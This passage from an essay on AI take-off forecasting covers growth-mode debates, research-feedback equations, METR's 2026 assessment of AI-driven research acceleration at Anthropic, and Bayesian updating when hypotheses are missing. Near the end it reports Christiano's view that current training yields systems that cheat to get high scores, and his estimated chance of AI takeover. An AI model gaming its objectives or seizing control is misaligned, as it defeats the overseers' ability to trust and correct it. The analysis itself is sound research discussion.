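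Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, and he questioned why a small group of AI systems should do better.

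Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had chosen the wrong past cases: farming set too low a standard, and the relevant cases were earlier, such as the appearance of human brains. In his post "The Weak Inside View", he explained why he distrusted extrapolating from past growth. Base rates work well when the new case has the same causes as the old ones. For example, students can predict when they will finish a thesis from how long other students took. But past economic growth came from human brains that stayed much the same, so its cause would change if machines began to do the thinking and to redesign themselves.

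Yudkowsky thought that someone who understood the causes could say that progress should speed up at a certain point, but not that its doubling time would halve or that this would happen in a given year. This limit is sensible, but it makes his view hard to test, because "faster, at some point" would fit Hanson's two-week doubling time, a four-year doubling time and many outcomes in between. Yudkowsky was also generalising from past cases, and the one he relied on most, the difference between chimpanzees and humans, is the only one of its kind.

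Paul Christiano gives a causal argument for the opposite expectation. He argued in an essay, which Yudkowsky responds to in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. If the slightly worse system could already transform the economy, investors would pay to build it first. Christiano thinks humans overtook chimpanzees abruptly because evolution did not select either species for usefulness. AI developers are trying to build useful systems, so he expects usefulness to improve steadily, even if other features of the technology change suddenly.

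Yudkowsky replied that small differences in a technology can have enormous effects. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations if each produces 1.001. He also accused Christiano of protecting his conclusion by declaring every sudden advance to be outside the right reference class. When Christiano asked for historical examples of sudden advances, Yudkowsky named nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the Go program AlphaGo, among others.

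AI Impacts' data offer some support for Christiano. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities, 73 occurred in 16 measures of product features that are desirable but not the main purpose, such as a ship's size. The six measures closer to a product's purpose had only two, both equal to less than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons also fit this pattern, as they were an enormous jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. However, six measures is a small sample, and none of them comes from a technology that could improve itself. The pair's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad also did little to settle the matter.

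Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable*, a historical critique of such forecasts, that these disagreements are philosophical ones about history rather than technical ones about AI. One is over how far back to look. Someone who starts with the first humans, or with the Big Bang, sees acceleration that a historian of the last fifty years may not see, and no experiment can show which period is right. Fisher and Severini also show that people have made wrong predictions with both exponential and S-shaped curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since passed 90%.

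They conclude that the debate depends on questions that "may never be fully answerable". This seems right about the choice between two million years of history and two hundred, but it is too pessimistic about shorter forecasts, since Modis' curve clearly failed within two decades.

### The size and direction of the next break

A forecaster with a correct rate would know how likely a break is but not how large it would be. Seismologists also know how earthquake sizes vary, because they have measured so many. In a typical region, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Hanson had three ratios between growth modes, and he forecast the next economy's speed by assuming the fourth would be similar. AI Impacts' discontinuities range in size from ten years to about 10,000, so an average would depend mostly on a few extreme cases.

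The past cases contain even less information about the direction of a break. AI Impacts searched for progress that came early and did not count trends that stalled. It found one substantial jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, but the record set in 1976 still stood decades later. Each of Hanson's modes is also faster than the one before. Fisher and Severini cite evidence that breaks can slow progress, including an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. A forecaster who used Hanson's modes or AI Impacts' jumps to predict the direction of the next break would expect an acceleration because of how researchers chose the cases.

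Suppose the time horizon is doubling every four months and will grow 64-fold in two years if nothing changes. A forecaster accepts the 42% chance of a break and thinks it equally likely to halve the doubling time or to double it. If the break came immediately, the horizon would grow 4,096-fold if the doubling time halved and eightfold if it doubled. The median forecast is still 64-fold, but the average rises to about 900-fold, almost entirely because of the 21% chance of an acceleration. If the forecaster instead thought that every break would be a slowdown, the average would fall to about 40-fold. The count of past breaks supports both forecasts equally well, because it gives only the chance of a break, not its direction.

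## What take-off models assume will stay the same

A take-off model starts from an account of how research produces better AI, while a count of past breaks leaves out their causes. The forecaster changes one part of the account, so that AI systems do the research instead of people, and calculates how fast progress would then be. Unlike a trend line, the model can predict that growth will speed up or slow down after the change. But the calculation works only if the rest of the account is still true after the change.

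### The feedback equation

Most take-off models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of A = k × L^a × A^(−b)

where A is the capability of AI systems, L is the amount of research input and k is a constant. The exponent a gives the returns to research. If a is 0.5, four times as much research doubles the growth rate. The exponent b describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and research input stays the same, the growth rate halves by the time AI is four times as capable, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

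While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy computers. Under full automation, better AI systems are also better researchers. If L then grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a − b), and each doubling of capability takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. For example, if the first doubling after full automation takes six months, the second takes 6 × 2^(b − a) months.

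| a − b | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 months | 28 months | 32 months |
| 0.1 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months | Never |
| −0.1 | 11.2 months | 84 months | Never |

Nothing can double forever, so something would interrupt the growth in the first two rows. But ten doublings would already make AI about 1,000 times as capable, and those doublings take three times as long in the last row as in the first.

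The forecast therefore depends on the difference between a and b, and data from before automation barely fix it. When growth is steady, the increase in research input exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so

a × growth rate of L = b × growth rate of A

This gives the ratio a/b but not the difference a − b. If capability has grown 1.2 times as fast as research input, then a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, a difference of 0.1, fit as well as a = 1.8 and b = 1.5, a difference of 0.3.

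A forecaster could separate the two cases only by watching how quickly growth settles after a sudden change in research input. If A roughly triples each year, growth gets halfway to its new steady rate in about 15 months when b is 0.5 and about five months when b is 1.5. Estimates of AI progress are too noisy to distinguish these reliably.

Even the ratio is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put it at about one. They assume that research input triples each year and that algorithmic efficiency does too, so that training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power each year. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold, for the whole training process. If research input triples each year, these estimates imply ratios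 from about 0.4 to 2.1, so the past data do not show whether a is larger than b.

All these data describe human researchers. The exponents might change when AI systems replace those researchers, just as the economic relations that Lucas criticised can change when policy changes.

### What two models hold fixed

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) puts this feedback into a model of the whole economy. He measures take-off from the point at which AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point at which it could do all of them. Each point requires a certain amount of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips and attracts more investment, so effective compute grows faster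 and AI becomes able to do the next tasks sooner. Davidson's median estimate for the length of take-off was about three years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research inside an AI company. In the first stage, AI systems automate coding. In the second, they acquire research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The last stage is an intelligence explosion that ends in systems much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to fully automate coding.

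Both models include a mechanism that has not yet operated at full strength, but they keep much else constant.

| | Davidson's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents | Returns to research keep the same values throughout a run | The same |
| Tasks | AI works through a given set of economic tasks | Research consists of coding and research taste |
| Bottlenecks | A fixed rule limits how far automated tasks can make up for the others | A fixed rule combines labour with computing power for experiments |
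| Human decisions | Investment follows a set pattern as AI becomes useful | Companies do not deliberately slow down |

The forecasters run these models many times with different values, which accounts for uncertainty about the size of an exponent but not for the possibility that research depends on a third skill that nobody included.

The bottleneck rule can matter as much as the exponents. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.7, so growth accelerates if all research input rises with A. Now suppose computing power for experiments, which companies have to buy, has half the weight in research input. Automation then multiplies only the other half, and the effective value of a falls to 0.5. This lowers a − b from 0.3 to −0.2, and growth fades unless companies keep adding computing power.

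In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a predecessor of the AI Futures Model. One version of that model made each doubling of the time horizon 10% shorter than the last. titotal objected that a curve of this shape reaches infinity by a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes five months, for example, ten doublings take about 33 months and 20 take about 44. If today's AI systems were 1,000 times worse, the forecast would be only 11 months later, compared with 50 months on an ordinary exponential. titotal also argued that the shape had little evidence behind it and fitted past data poorly.

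Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended its general shape. He argued that a system able to do every task people can would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, the doublings must get shorter at some point. He also thought that people who have to make decisions about AI are better off with a rough model than with none. His first argument is sound, but it does not show that the shortening has begun or that 10% is the right figure, which were the assumptions that produced the early dates.

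The AI Futures Model, which replaced an earlier model in December 2025, forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. The AI Futures Project said this was in significant part because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

### How strong the loop was in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power, which is a narrower question than when take-off will happen. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from full automation. Fully automated research can still slow down if ideas get harder to find fast enough, although I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

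Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed one:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The first is the ratio a/b, which they set to one. The third comes from the relation between training compute and a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points whenever compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

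The second number is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

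But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the gain would have been 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The paper also explains why an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the figure to 1.98, and it can never exceed two. At first, this acceleration would look from the outside like the start of an explosion.

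New algorithms may also be of little use without larger computers. Because evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms give no further benefit until training computation catches up. In that case, the standard method of measuring algorithmic progress, which treats algorithms and computing power as interchangeable, would greatly overestimate what automated research could achieve with existing chips.

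The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. AI systems could become much better at coding and optimisation, where a computer can check the results, while their usefulness in the wider economy grew slowly. A forecaster who saw AI research accelerate therefore could not infer that everything else would accelerate as much.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of the outside researchers had good data on how much AI was speeding up the leading companies. Anthropic had committed to watching for such a speedup. Its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by that point and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

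Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. In September it still found no sustained doubling, although Zvi Mowshowitz notes that its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By early November, Anthropic was warning investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

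METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and too little detail, and METR thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

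The best public evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express reports a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the scores support a substantial acceleration, though a full doubling is uncertain. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

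The evidence about what caused the acceleration is weaker. METR was confident that training computation had not started to grow faster. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such reports should be treated with caution, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI tools saved them time when the tools slowed them down.

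Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe some of what was missing. It also said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

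McCandlish's reason for secrecy is credible because the removed material probably contained useful research methods. But the secrecy leaves the public with one measured result, the faster rise in scores, and an expert judgement about its cause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR does not accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

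According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR itself gave two reasons why the doubling might be an overestimate. First, the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Naam's figures on daily work at OpenAI and Google also suggest this. Second, Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look larger.

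Other explanations seemed reasonable earlier in the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Anthropic had simply caught up with its rivals, or had used an unusually large amount of computing power on one model, an increase it could not keep repeating. He doubted at the time that a feedback loop was responsible. METR's finding on training computation counts against the second explanation. The first is harder to rule out with data from a single company, but catching up would not explain why the fast pace continued once Anthropic had some of the best models.

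### From a doubled pace to a date

To get any date from a doubled pace, forecasters also had to decide how much AI was helping researchers and whether that help would keep growing.

Cotra (2026) worked through the first step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see its full report. Progress depends on both algorithms and training computation, and training computation had not accelerated. If training computation had supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Because the speed-up and its cause were uncertain, Cotra used a range of two to three times.

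Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raised her estimate to about tenfold. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

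The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. A two- to threefold speed-up would require only 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour if labour had two-thirds of the weight, but 8 to 27 times as much if it had one-third. The estimate's agreement with the staff's own reports gives some support to equal weights, but those reports are too unreliable to confirm the assumption.

Cotra then argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If 12 times as much labour really did make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the exponent on labour in the feedback equation would be about 0.37, because 12^0.37 is about 2.5. With a fixed supply of computing power, and AI labour growing in proportion to A, progress would keep accelerating, as Cotra's argument assumes, only if b were below 0.37. METR's published findings contain no estimate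 of b. METR reported no sign of a significant bottleneck, but its analysis of bottlenecks was among the material Anthropic removed.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days after METR published. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is the result of attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. They judged that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though events overall had moved more slowly than in the scenario.

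Different forecasting methods gave different dates for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
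| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

After weighing these results, the forecasters put their own medians between May and November 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecast of a superhuman researcher is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet they published it partly to persuade companies and governments to slow down. If they succeed and no such system appears in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong, because its condition will not have been met.

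The five methods agree fairly well, but most use data from the same company, so they are not five independent confirmations. The February date is the least secure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Selecting the few runs that reached that speed-up shows what the model implies if its structure is correct, but a result this unlikely is also evidence that the structure is wrong.

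Suppose that a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and had 10% confidence in some other model that gave it a 40% chance. After seeing the result, the forecaster should give the other model a probability of 53%:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 0.53

The other model might forecast a later date, for instance because it assumes the acceleration will soon end. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had failed and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that adding just one more observation, a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May 2026, moved the model's forecast noticeably later.

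### New data and changed assumptions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in a year, for different reasons. In December 2025 it moved them three to five years later, largely because it changed its assumption about how much AI helps before coding is fully automated. METR's investigation measured almost exactly this and found that AI helped far more than the new model predicted, so the revision had moved an important assumption in the wrong direction.

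The AI Futures Project revised its timelines in spring after three months of monitoring new results. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is a less demanding milestone than a superhuman researcher, since it only requires that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. In August the project improved the model and its evidence, but the dates barely changed.

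November's revision was the largest, and new data caused most of it. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected one sooner than his co-authors, had previously given a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. The authors found that extending the faster recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, would produce a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. They could therefore justify a much earlier date without the model's most contested claim, that the loop will keep getting stronger.

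They did need an assumption about research taste, because no benchmark in the ECI directly measures how well an AI system chooses experiments. In the median run that matched the November speed-up, AI systems had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If their true level was much lower, AI systems improving at the same rate would take longer to match the best researchers.

The size of the surprise outside the project also suggests that the data were new. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both estimates look low after a doubling at one company, though that doubling does not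 settle whether the threefold acceleration will happen.

Mowshowitz disputes that the data were new. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and that forecasters who changed their minds in November were correcting their earlier failure to believe the companies. He is partly right, but companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, especially before selling shares to the public, so a forecaster could reasonably have discounted their statements until outsiders had seen the internal scores. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

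Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual take-off, now expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Mother Jones also quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government.

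METR's findings are evidence about how soon AI capability will increase. The takeover forecast also depends on Christiano's view that current training methods produce systems that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them, so someone could accept the capability forecast and reject the takeover forecast. A takeover in 2027 would also be hard to reconcile with the slow take-off Christiano used to expect, because the world economy has not begun the rapid growth he thought would come first.

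Sceptics have mostly attacked the evidence. One critic of intelligence-explosion scenarios, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra herself called for far more and better concrete evidence. The forecasters who revised their dates are also a small group who read the same report and often advise one another. Cotra, for example, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for helping with her post. Their agreement shows that several informed people interpret METR's findings similarly, but it adds little evidence beyond those findings.

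Companies could reduce the disagreement by running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI systems providing the extra labour, and comparing how much progress they make. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The results would show how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and so how soon a bottleneck might appear. Companies would have to repeat the experiments as AI systems took over new parts of research, because an exponent measured with today's systems may not hold for later ones.

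## Assigning probabilities when some possibilities are unknown

The forecaster in the last section could raise her confidence in a rival to the AI Futures Model from 10% to 53% only because the rival implied a definite probability for the surprising result. If the rival is "something nobody has thought of yet", she has no basis for calculating that probability.

### When the truth is not on the list

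Her calculation used Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a credence, or degree of belief, in response to evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

new credence in H = P(H) × P(E | H) / total

where P(H) is the old credence and P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. The total adds up the same product for every hypothesis, so it has to cover every way in which the evidence could have come about.

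Assigning probabilities is easy when all the possibilities are known. Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* describes a factory where every can opener comes from one of two machines. The new machine makes 5,000 can openers a day, of which 1% are defective, and the old one makes 1,000, of which 3% are defective. The new machine therefore makes 50 defective can openers a day and the old one makes 30, so a defective can opener has a 62.5% chance of coming from the new machine.

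*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) gives an example in which the list of possibilities is incomplete. A food inspector thinks a kitchen is equally likely to be careful, with 1% of its dishes infected, or careless, with 20% infected. She tests five dishes, and all test positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one, so she becomes more than 99.9999% certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

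If she had initially given contaminated strips a credence of only 1%, the five results would have raised it to 98%. But updating could never have led her to this hypothesis, because leaving it off the list amounted to giving it a credence of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Testing more dishes would have made matters worse, since each positive result would have favoured "careless" over "careful" by another factor of 20.

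The inspector did have a warning, because the results were very improbable under both hypotheses on her list. The AI Futures Model's 4% was a milder warning of the same kind. Such a warning suggests that a hypothesis may be missing, but not which one.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The obvious remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony named this the catch-all hypothesis. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, debated whether light consists of particles or waves. A careful physicist would have reserved some probability for both theories being false.

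The catch-all completes the list, but it has no definite likelihood. Some of the theories nobody has thought of would make the evidence certain, and others would make it impossible. Salmon concludes that working out the likelihood would mean guessing "the future history of science", which nobody can do reliably. Popper had made much the same objection to historicism.

If the forecaster's 10% had belonged to a catch-all instead of a definite rival, the catch-all's likelihood could have been anything from 0 to 1, so her new credence in it could have been anything from 0 to 74%.

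Salmon avoids the problem by comparing only two theories at a time. The ratio of their credences after the evidence is the old ratio multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, so the catch-all cancels out. This is enough for a scientist choosing which of two theories to work on, but a forecaster needs the probability of each theory. A theory that is six times as probable as its rival has a probability of about 86% if there are no other possibilities, but only 6% if the catch-all has a probability of 93%.

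Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, ask how anyone could form an idea of all the other ways the world might be when, by assumption, some of them are beyond her grasp. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all and argues that people who become aware of something new are learning to draw finer distinctions among possibilities they had already allowed for. A forecaster can manage with a more modest catch-all, which Steele and Stefánsson themselves accept and which stands for whatever a person suspects she has left out.

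### Unconceived alternatives

How much credence the catch-all deserves depends partly on how often it has been true in the past. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that it has repeatedly been true in fundamental science. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is a good method only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford found that they repeatedly missed theories that would have fitted the evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted.

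Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry that part's features to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both had developed from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably also missing alternatives to their best theories.

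The main reply, made by the philosopher Michael Devitt, is that scientists now have better methods, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Stanford answered that modern science may be worse at exploring alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants favour cautious projects. Neither argument shows how many alternatives AI researchers are missing. AI companies have large budgets and strong reasons to try unusual ideas, but they also copy one another's successes.

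Stanford's argument gives more reason to doubt explanations than short-range predictions. Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the positions of the planets well with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Similarly, a forecaster who didn't anticipate reasoning models could have extended the trend in AI capability for a year past September 2024 with little error. An unconceived alternative undermines a forecast only if considering it would have changed the predicted number.

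### Known possibilities with unknown odds

Economists have long discussed a different problem, in which people can list the possibilities but have no good basis for assigning them probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from past cases, from uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual for either. An insurer covering thousands of similar houses faces risk, while an entrepreneur launching a new kind of product faces uncertainty.

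John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. He considered the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead uncertain in a way that roulette was not. "We simply do not know," he wrote of such matters. Keynes was not describing unawareness, since people in 1937 could imagine a European war.

In AI forecasting, an agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs is a Knightian uncertainty, because nobody has a well-supported probability for it. Forecasters can still describe it, so they can make a forecast conditional on whether it happens. The AI Futures Project did this by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. But forecasters cannot make a forecast conditional on a possibility they have never thought of, which is the limit MacIntyre illustrated with the wheel.

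### Making room for a new hypothesis

When somebody eventually thinks of the missing possibility, the forecaster has to revise her credences to include it. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that she should keep the ratios between her credences in the old possibilities the same.

Suppose public benchmark scores stop rising for six months. A forecaster considers two explanations. She gives a credence of 0.6 to the idea that current training methods are running out of improvements, and 0.4 to a shortage of chips. She then learns of a third possibility, that a fault in a widely used testing program has been marking correct answers wrong, and gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old explanations, so she multiplies each by 0.8:

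0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The first explanation is still one and a half times as probable as the second. The rule is attractive because it changes only what the discovery gives her a reason to change, and a faulty testing program has nothing to do with whether chips are scarce. But reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much credence the new explanation should get. If she had given it 0.5, the others would have fallen to 0.3 and 0.2, which would also have satisfied the rule.

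### When the old ratios should change

The rule fails when a discovery bears on one old hypothesis more than another. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning your surprise birthday party. This should make you think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because your main evidence for the affair now has another explanation.

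The same can happen with AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress inside AI companies are equally likely, and gives public scores a 20% chance of flattening if progress is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow. When the scores flatten, her credences become 20% for fast progress and 80% for slow. She then realises that companies may be withholding their best models, which would flatten public scores whether progress was fast or slow. If she thinks there was a 50% chance of withholding from the start, the probability of flat scores was 60% with fast progress and 90% with slow. Her credences should now be 40% for fast progress and 60% for slow. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the ratio between them at one to four.

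A defender of the rule could restrict it to discoveries that are irrelevant to comparing the old hypotheses. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two cases to argue that no formal restriction will work.

In the first case, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. You know of no other tenants, so you treat "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" as equivalent. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you assign 0.2 to that person being the singer, it is natural to lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord to 0.4 each, so the probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

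In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on that side instead. A new picture on the tails side doesn't make tails more likely, so heads should stay at 0.5. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, you should take all of it from the lion, which falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

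The two cases have the same structure, with Bob replacing the lion and the landlord replacing heads, but they call for different changes to your probabilities. You can tell them apart only because you know how coins and households work. Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes towards many possibilities they have not consciously considered, and that these attitudes determine the right change. One such attitude is how surprised they would be by another tenant. She does not claim that her suggestion covers radically new concepts, which are the hardest cases for AI forecasting.

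Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers that people should first work out how the new possibility changes their picture of the options, and only then assign credences. This advice is sensible and explains why the cases differ, but the first step still requires knowledge of the subject. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a reasonable default for a forecaster who has checked that the discovery doesn't affect how likely her old possibilities are relative to each other. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, wrote that epistemologists still had no satisfactory account of this.

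### A reserve, a range or no number

These rules apply after the discovery. A forecaster who publishes today has three main options for handling possibilities that nobody has described yet.

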